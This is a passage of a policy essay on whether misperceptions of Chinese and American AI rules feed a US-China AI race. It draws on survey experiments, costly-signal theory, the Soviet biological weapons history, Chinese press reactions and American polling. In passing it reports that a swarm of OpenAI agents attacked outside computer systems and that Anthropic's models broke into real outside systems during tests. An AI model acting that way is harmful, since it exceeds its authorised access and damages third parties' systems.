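The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before answering, which many scholars had expected to help. Doing so made Americans more willing to respond to a conciliatory step with one of their own. But Chinese respondents tended to interpret the conciliatory step as weakness, and thinking about the American view made them more inclined to escalate in response.

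Abbe suggests that Americans' reactions may now be closer to those of the Chinese respondents. By 2024, 42% of Americans called China an enemy, and although opinion has since softened, 71% still viewed it unfavorably in 2026.

Later experiments by Bell and Quek (2025), reported in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, were just as discouraging. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023, reminding respondents of reasons to feel less threatened, such as trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and each side's fear of the other. None of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, also based on surveys, is more hopeful, arguing that considering an issue from other countries' perspectives raises support for international agreements, though party loyalty undercuts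 the effect.

Findings about ordinary people may also apply to the leaders who run foreign policy. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two. Meeting in groups doesn't seem to reduce hawkish biases, since Kertzer and colleagues found in three large experiments that groups were as prone to them as individuals.

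A more serious limitation is that these scenarios were about military confrontation. A law that makes companies test chatbots is less frightening than a warship, so people might judge it more calmly, or they might give it so little attention that it doesn't change their opinion of the rival.

### Cheap words and costly signals

Leaders have good reason to distrust a rival's peaceful words, since an aggressive state would say the same things. They therefore look for costly signals, actions that a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing. Quek describes four kinds in work listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. For AI, they might work as follows:

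- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start and can't be recovered. A government might destroy a dangerous model that was expensive to train.
- **Tied hands** cost something only if the state breaks its word. A leader who publicly promises safety tests would be embarrassed to abandon them.
- **Installment costs** continue over time, like the cost of hosting foreign inspectors every year.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the state can earn them back by keeping its promise. A company might build an expensive testing laboratory that pays for itself only if it goes on testing.

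In Quek's experiments, all four costly signaling mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when the costs were low.

Helen Toner and two colleagues applied these ideas to AI companies in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They treated Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot Claude as a costly signal, since the company gave up a chance to be first. By the same logic, Xi's statement that AI should remain under human control is a weak signal, since he gave up little by making it. China's filing system is a costly signal, because companies lose weeks or months to it, but it mainly signals how much Beijing cares about speech.

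In three earlier experiments, Quek found that determined players were more likely to pay a sunk cost to signal their resolve, but their opponents didn't give way as the senders expected. These experiments were about threats, not reassurance, but a government that delays its own AI companies could easily make the same mistake and assume that its rival will notice the sacrifice.

How people interpret a signal also depends on who they are. Kertzer and two colleagues tested members of Israel's parliament and found that costly signals affected their judgments. But how credible the members found a signal varied a good deal, and depended more on their general views of foreign policy than on their military or political experience. In another experiment, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information.

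Chinese leaders may have their own reasons to obscure why they are showing restraint. In a 2015 survey experiment in China by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, people approved of a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute if the leader cited China's peaceful identity or the cost of conflict to its development. Approval fell if the leader backed down under American military threats. A Chinese government that limited its AI partly in response to Washington would therefore be wise to present the limits as its own idea, which would make it harder for Americans to tell that their policy had worked.

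### Biological weapons

States have both doubted real restraint and trusted false restraint on biological weapons. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons, ended American research on their offensive use and ordered the stockpile destroyed. The United States carried this out. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned their development, production and stockpiling but included no inspections.

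Many Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, who became a senior manager in the Soviet program and later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their work instead of ending it. In the early 1970s, as Moscow was agreeing to the Biological Weapons Convention, it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

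American officials saw their renunciation of biological weapons as a large and obvious sacrifice. Soviet officials may have thought the United States was giving up little, because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons and its own officials doubted that biological weapons were of much military use. The Americans may also have undermined their own signal. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that American double agents had fed the Soviets false reports of a secret American program. If so, some Soviet analysts had what looked like good evidence, and their mistake came from deception rather than misperception.

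Disbelief was only one reason for the buildup. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how Soviet scientists won money and influence by promising the military new weapons from genetic engineering. These scientists had a strong incentive to believe in a secret American program, or at least to say they did. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have stopped if it had been certain that Nixon meant what he said.

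Western governments made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, and Washington raised the matter in 1980 but did not know how large the Soviet program was. Some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons. Meselson later led an investigation in Russia, and in 1994 he and his colleagues published evidence that most of the victims had lived or worked directly downwind of the laboratory.

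The Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1975, but the West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

Satellite images disproved the missile gap within a few years because missile launchers are large and have only one purpose. But a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, and a data center training a dangerous AI model looks the same from above as one training a harmless chatbot.

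## What does China believe about American and European AI rules?

Chinese officials and state media say much more about what the United States wants from AI than about how it regulates AI. They usually describe American policy as a bid for dominance or an attempt to contain China, and less often as neglect of safety. Americans who argue for racing China also tend to discuss China's aims rather than its rules.

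American statements directly support the charge that the United States seeks dominance in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI," as Transformer points out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that some American officials use "safety" to mean American leadership.

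### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, drew the fullest Chinese reaction so far. Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible."

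China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony." Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. A Global Times editorial said the true agenda was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

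They could cite Amodei's own proposals. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible," a phrase that appears in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

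In May, Anthropic had published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the paper in June. By September, Chinese commentators had good reason to expect the essay to call for containment, which it did.

The evidence that the safety concerns are a pretext is much weaker. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer. Neither reason involves China. The first step he proposed would also open Anthropic to inspection regardless of what Beijing did.

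Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. The two aims can be compatible, because a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken. But the plan looks like a bad deal from China's perspective, because China would lose access to chips now in return for later talks that might leave it behind for good. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that America has forced on China alone.

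Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. A Chinese official who saw this as pressure would be right, even though its purpose is a deal on safety.

### Two American camps, one Chinese explanation

Trump rejected the call to slow down within a day of its being made, which counted against the view that it was American strategy. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, several Chinese experts explained the disagreement away by arguing that both camps want to contain China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said officials were protecting American hegemony while companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. He doubted that any company would slow down: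 "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

This is close to the error Jervis described, in which leaders see a rival as more united than it is. The experts were right that Amodei, Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson all want America to stay ahead, but that doesn't mean they are carrying out a common plan. Amodei wanted governments to make every leading AI company accept inspectors, Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the danger a hoax.

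In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Irene Zhang recalls explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who has spent years around AI researchers. She told him that Amodei believes in liberal democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The acquaintance was baffled that there was nothing else to it. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls carefully but miss how sincere Americans can be, and how much they fight among themselves, because they keep looking for a coordinated plot against China.

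The commercial explanations in the Chinese press fit her description. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper, open Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company seems more valuable when people think its technology will decide the fate of nations. Both could be partly right, since Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market debut. Some American investors voiced much the same suspicion.

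### How far state media show what people believe

The Chinese Communist Party controls the Global Times. The paper's editors choose which experts to quote, and its English edition is written largely for foreigners. Its articles are therefore good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what officials think.

China's official statements and actions sometimes differ. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing publicly promotes open AI but privately fears a closed American model it can't get. On September 14, the day the foreign ministry complained about fearmongering, China's national standards committee released its third AI safety framework, which includes its own warnings about self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people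 might assume.

Some people close to the government were milder too. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing the next day that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing, ABC News reported. Anyone who read only the Global Times that week would have thought China was less willing to talk than it probably was.

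But some of the hostility is sincere. On September 13 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and Zhang found the reaction on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. She argues that the Chinese group in closest contact with American AI researchers is coming to see them as simply anti-Chinese.

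Censorship affects even this evidence. Liu broke off a passage about communism because he worried that censors would block it, but they left his attack on Anthropic online, and state-owned media covered it sympathetically. A colleague who agreed with Amodei might well have kept quiet. The anger is real, but such posts don't show how many Chinese researchers share it.

### Is the United States unregulated?

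Chinese criticism of American laxity is usually about priorities. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that Washington is increasingly focused on containing China, while safety and long-term risks are in danger of "being pushed aside." That is a fair account of how the race argument works. Neither this Global Times report nor the one about the two American camps mentions any American AI law.

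By late 2026 the United States had a mix of state laws, voluntary promises and sudden federal interventions, so an observer in Beijing would be wrong to call it unregulated.

| American measure | What it does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Make large AI developers disclose safety information | Yes |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Offers the government access to top models up to thirty days before release | No, on paper |
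| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks | Yes |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Commits six companies to internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws and also calls for binding federal tests. These laws are lighter than China's filing system, though SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally.

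The federal government has been stricter than its own documents suggest. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

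Chinese commentators are used to seeing export controls used against China, so they could easily overlook that Washington had used them to hold back a leading American company. They would also have trouble learning how the American testing system works, because officials were keeping the details secret, as The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. China's filing process for generative AI is similarly opaque. In both countries, a foreigner who read only the published rules would underestimate the government's control over new models.

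The White House Accord is weaker but has some deadlines. The six companies agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). It is too early to say how much effect the audits will have.

The Chinese observer would be right that Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and that the federal system relies on promises and on the discretion of a president who calls the gravest risk a hoax. His administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The government can order a company to withdraw a model in June and allow it to restore the model in July, which is a form of control, but the company doesn't know what standard it has to meet. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that such restraint will last.

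### Has Western deregulation held back a Chinese AI law?

Samm Sacks, a New America fellow, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. Presumably their opponents could now reply that guardrails would slow China down while America moved ahead, the same argument that opponents of regulation in America make about China.

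This is the most direct evidence that American policy has affected the Chinese debate, but it is thin. It comes secondhand from one unnamed participant, who had a reason to want Washington to change its tone. The participant said an argument had become harder to make, but didn't identify any rule that Beijing had dropped or weakened as a result.

The dates also don't show whether American deregulation held back China's AI law. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its 2025 plan, published that May. America's AI Action Plan came two months later, so it can't have caused the omission. Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025 came early enough to have influenced it, but so did DeepSeek's success, which gave Beijing a domestic reason not to disturb the industry. In 2026, Chinese officials promised faster work on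 a law even though Trump was still hostile to most AI regulation, so if American deregulation was holding them back, the effect wasn't very strong.

Chinese scholars and companies rarely cite US policy in public as a reason to go without an AI law. They may not find the argument persuasive, or they may find it embarrassing to make, because state media present American neglect of safety as a fault and Chinese governance as the responsible alternative. Ma Jihua, for example, told the Global Times that China was advancing technology and governance together. A company lobbying against a new rule could still cite US policy in private without leaving a public record.

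Chinese skeptics can draw a more respectable argument from Europe. In a 2024 article that used the EU's AI Act as a case study, Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University in Beijing, favored regulating AI according to where people use it rather than through one uniform scheme of risk levels. Europe's delay of its high-risk rules partly supports his view. But Chinese readers would be wrong to conclude that Europe has given up on regulating AI, because Chinese developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models there must still follow the act's rules for those models.

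Learning from Europe's difficulties would count as racing only if Beijing left out a safeguard it otherwise wanted, for fear of falling behind. A government might prefer several narrow laws to one broad law simply because they work better, and China regulated AI that way before the AI Act existed. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment calls the Chinese approach iterative, and says that regulators have shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.

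News from America can also help Chinese advocates of stricter rules. In the Global Times, Chen criticizes Washington's race mentality but also reports that Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems four times during tests, and that OpenAI had rated its GPT-6 Astra model a critical cybersecurity risk. Both facts came from the companies themselves. A Chinese scholar who wants binding tests for dangerous abilities can cite them without praising American policy.

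## Do these beliefs reduce support for regulation and speed up the race?

Fear of China probably makes some Americans less willing to support AI rules, but in polls more Americans choose rules than speed. No published experiment appears to have tested whether false beliefs about Chinese rules also reduce support. There is even less evidence on whether such beliefs speed up the race.

| Step | State of the evidence |
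|---|---|
| Opponents of AI rules cite competition with China | Documented |
| Fear of China lowers public support for limits on AI | Plausible; it happened in one poll that had no comparison group |
| Mistaken beliefs about Chinese rules lower that support | Untested |
| Fear of China changes what officials decide | Documented for chip exports, plausible for safety rules |
| Mistaken beliefs about Chinese rules change what officials decide | Untested |
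| Beijing speeds up or drops safeguards in response to American policy | Plausible for chip controls; for weaker American safety rules, one secondhand remark |

### What voters choose

In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. A majority did, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The firm's public summary names no outside sponsor and gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the majority is unknown.

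The firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025, and most chose rules even though the rules would make American companies less competitive globally. Most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, so indifference to China doesn't explain their choice.

Other pollsters have worded the choice differently. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the results of Gallup's work with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American technology. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters. TIME reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors caution. The closest result came from an online survey of 1,000 registered voters on March 9 and 10, 2026, reported in Napolitan News Service's *39%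 Say AI is Good for America* (2026).

| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News (Balara) | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
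| AI Policy Institute (TIME) | Use America's lead to impose safety limits on every country | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Napolitan News Service | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |

The cautious side won every time, but its margin ranged from 10 to 71 points. Gallup didn't name China, and it asked about keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than adding them. Fox also named China and still found a large majority for caution, so naming China can't fully explain the differences. Fox's cautious option was a "careful approach," which doesn't commit anyone to a law. The Napolitan question mentioned strict government regulation and its possible drawbacks, and almost a quarter of voters weren't sure.

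The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. Support for federal oversight varied widely, from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory safety standards. Only 8% chose the alternative to those standards, which was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. That option was less attractive than one an advocate of light regulation would have written.

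### Wanting to win and wanting rules

Polls that don't ask people to choose can make the public seem much more eager to race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was just as high. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House about the race.

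But RAND didn't ask what people would give up to win. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly. So at least 59% held both views.

Americans also seem to consider AI leadership less urgent than other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Pew's June survey also found only moderate enthusiasm for leadership.

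The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists, commissioned a poll with a similar result, which Semafor reported in March (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The coalition's members fear that AI will take their work, so they have a stake in the result, and the Semafor story doesn't give the sample size or exact questions. People could also agree both that AI needs guardrails and that America should lead China, so we can't tell from the popularity of each view which one they would give up.

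None of these polls measured what people believe about Chinese rules. In a trade-off question, pollsters tell people to suppose that regulation might make America lose its lead, then ask what they would prefer. Someone who picks regulation may think the lead isn't worth the danger, or may not believe that regulation would have that effect. The first person could reject the race argument even if every factual claim in it were true, while the second might turn against regulation if a lobbyist made a convincing case.

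### What happens when people hear about China

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, comes closer to testing the race argument. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limiting rapid development fell to 50% and support for allowing it rose to 33%.

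The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may have come from repeating the question. The effect might also have faded by the next day. Respondents also heard no counterarguments, such as that a race would make an accident more likely.

The pollsters also asked whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an international agreement limiting AI, and 74% did not. This belief about Chinese restraint concerns a future promise, so a person could know China's AI regulations thoroughly and still expect Beijing to cheat on a treaty.

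The best-known experiment on race messages is now old. In 2019 researchers at GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, published GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and then gave some of them one of three short news articles:

- A national security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
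- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking spoke of using AI for the good of all people, in an article that also warned of war.

Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. But the people who read no article had also been told about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't measure how that news affects someone hearing it for the first time. Its questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, but not safety rules for American companies.

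Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. Support for more military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (−0.05). As in the Gallup poll, people who wanted their country to be strong didn't necessarily want it to race.

In late 2021, researchers emailed nearly all US state legislators, about 7,300 people, to invite them to a webinar on AI (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails contained a story, for example about growing competition with China or about a man police wrongly arrested because of face recognition. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to click on a link, sign up or attend than those who received only basic information about the organization behind the emails. Economic and geopolitical messages drew no more engagement than ethical ones, regardless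 of the legislators' party.

So mentioning China was not an especially effective way to get state legislators' attention in 2021. But that was before ChatGPT, and clicking on a story is very different from voting on a bill. Members of Congress might also react more strongly because they deal with foreign policy.

A more recent experiment, *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), suggests that Americans' opinions of China can change. Participants who watched influencers' TikTok videos became less likely to call China an enemy and more supportive of cooperating with it on security, but these results weaken when the researchers correct for the number of effects they tested. Nobody knows whether a factual account of China's filing procedure would have a similar effect.

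The opposite mistake, believing that Chinese rules already restrain the most dangerous AI, has been studied just as little. People who believe this might feel safer about regulating at home, or they might decide the problem is under control. Either reaction would be reasonable if the belief were true.

### Did a belief change a decision?

An official's speech is weak evidence of why the official acted. Stronger evidence would be a private memo in which officials weighed Chinese rules before a decision, a lawmaker who changed sides after learning about those rules, or a policy that changed after someone corrected a mistake about them.

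The nearest thing to a private record comes from the Biden administration. Transformer quotes a January 2025 Axios report, whose reporters said that "every background conversation" with Biden's top officials came back to China. Officials who speak to reporters without being named may still be trying to impress them, but the fear of China seems to have been real, since these remarks fit the administration's restrictions on chip exports.

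Yet the same administration imposed reporting rules on developers of the largest AI models. It responded to the race mainly by trying to slow China down. Believing in a race evidently doesn't force a government to deregulate.

Conservative think tanks that want the US to beat China have also drawn opposite conclusions about regulation. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* argues that freedom from regulation is the key to winning. Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China can force people to use AI, while Americans have to trust it first. If Heritage is right, a country that wants to win should regulate to build that trust. Heritage cites a survey in which 81% of people said laws or rules on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI.

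Votes in Congress are also weak evidence of beliefs. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws shows that the race argument can fail to win votes, but senators who feared China could have voted with the majority for other reasons. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), state legislators then saw an opening to write their own rules.

The Trump administration provides a rough test of whether policy changes when a belief about Chinese rules changes. In January 2025, David Sacks suggested that China obviously wouldn't burden its companies the way Biden had burdened American ones. By December, Trump was reportedly complaining that Chinese companies had the advantage of a single office to approve their AI. The description of China had changed almost completely, but the administration still wanted fewer American rules. This suggests that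 the belief didn't decide the policy. The test is rough because the two men were talking about different American rules and may never have agreed about China.

Trump's reversal on testing supports the same conclusion. Sheehan writes in a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary that competition with China "was used to block the first draft" of the order in May 2026. Trump signed a shorter version twelve days later. China's rules hadn't changed in the meantime, and America's lead can't have changed much, so something else must explain why he signed. Fear of China might still explain why the testing window shrank from ninety days to thirty.

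Any effect the race argument has had on federal policy probably didn't come from turning voters against regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, as the administration was trying to do. Ortutay and Sanders report that in September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. If the argument did affect policy, it more likely persuaded officials directly or gave them a respectable reason for something they already wanted to do.

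### Other explanations

Commercial interest explains much of the campaign against AI rules. Companies that would have to pay for safety tests have a reason to warn about China whether or not they believe the warning, and the record of lobbying shows that many do warn about it. But commercial interest explains who spreads the message better than why it works. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. That works only if some of the people being lobbied are afraid of China, even if the lobbyist isn't.

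A general dislike of regulation explains part of the opposition among politicians. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Among the Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with only 38% of the Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so these figures are rough, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also found less support for AI regulation among Republicans.

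Legislators have disagreed about AI rules for reasons unrelated to China. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after a debate about racial discrimination and whether the market or the government should deal with it. The same year in Illinois, some opponents of a bill on AI in hiring said its reporting requirement would burden small businesses. People who object to regulation on these grounds would presumably still object if they learned that China had stricter rules.

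This explanation fits politicians better than voters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found no link between people's political ideology and their support for regulating AI, though that result combines all seven countries and could hide a stronger pattern in the United States. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Even among the legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

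Fear of Chinese capability is the most serious alternative to misperceived rules as an explanation for policy. Most opponents of American rules talk about who is ahead, and the America's New Majority Project changed people's answers by mentioning China's possible lead. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about China leading. RAND took this to mean that the worry comes from people's broader views of China. If so, teaching them about AI rules would do little to reduce it. Learning that China had caught up while under heavier rules could even make them more worried.

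Still, beliefs about China's capability and its restraint are hard to separate. A fast-moving rival is less worrying if it also restrains its development, so people who fear China's speed have usually assumed something about its restraint. An experiment could vary the two separately by telling people that China is either two months or two years behind the United States, and that it either does or doesn't test its most powerful models for dangerous abilities. If only the size of the gap affected support for American rules, beliefs about Chinese restraint would matter little.

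American AI companies also race one another. The working paper *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes one race among about five companies, "perhaps just two," and another between the two superpowers. A company that mainly fears its American competitors has reason to welcome a rule that slows all American companies equally, but if it mainly fears China, it has reason to resist that rule, because Chinese developers would be free to continue.

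By that test, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose leaders called for slower development in September 2026, seem to be under a good deal of domestic pressure. Both also worry about China, and Amodei's plan included measures to hold it back, so a company can be under both kinds of pressure. Companies also risk little by calling for rules that may never come. But the domestic race would continue even if every AI executive in the US understood Chinese regulation perfectly.

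These explanations are compatible. A senator might dislike regulation, receive donations from an AI company, and sincerely fear China. The public record can't show what the senator would have done without a mistaken belief about Chinese rules, so it can't show whether that belief mattered.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that even talking about a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. According to Transformer, ÓhÉigeartaigh argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction," a chapter in a 2026 book, that the story of a race for decisive power could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

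Even if nobody lied, the belief that China is racing would make itself true in stages. Americans who held it would drop their own safeguards and try to hold China back. Chinese leaders would conclude that America wants to dominate them, and would speed up in response. Americans would then cite China's speed as proof that they were right all along.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make a cautious version of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence but "may feel compelled to do so" if the story becomes widely accepted. So far, they see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has been racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

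China's plans and spending partly support this view. Its AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and the government hasn't pooled the country's computing power in a single project. According to Transformer, the developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

However, low spending does not show that Chinese companies lack ambition. They have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they might spend far more if they could. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

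*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* reports that people who favor racing often say China would race whatever America did. There is a good case that China was competing hard before American companies began using the race to argue against regulation. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fear of losing began largely as a response to that plan. By May 2025 China accounted for over 70% of the world's AI patent filings, and Huawei was selling a chip comparable to top American ones, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2025). Marina Zhang (2026) describes a contest between the two governments for control of chips, models, supply chains and technical standards.

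This case makes it hard to believe that Americans invented the competition, but it doesn't show that fear of a rival drives China. A country might want to lead the world in AI for money and prestige, as countries do with cars. Patent filings are also a poor guide to who will build the most powerful models, since a company can file hundreds of patents for modest improvements.

The best evidence of one side reacting to the other concerns chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a "snowball effect," in which a cornered China looks for ways to put pressure on the United States. Fear of Chinese AI contributed to those controls, which gave Beijing a strong reason to develop its own chips. American fears therefore probably helped create a more determined competitor, but this could have happened even if neither government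 was wrong about the other's AI regulations.

The only evidence so far that weaker American safety rules have made China less careful is a secondhand remark from Shanghai that Trump's AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for guardrails. If China's promised AI law eventually imposes binding limits on the most powerful models while Washington still relies on voluntary ones, that would be evidence against such an effect.

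## Can better information about a rival's rules reduce the pressure to race?

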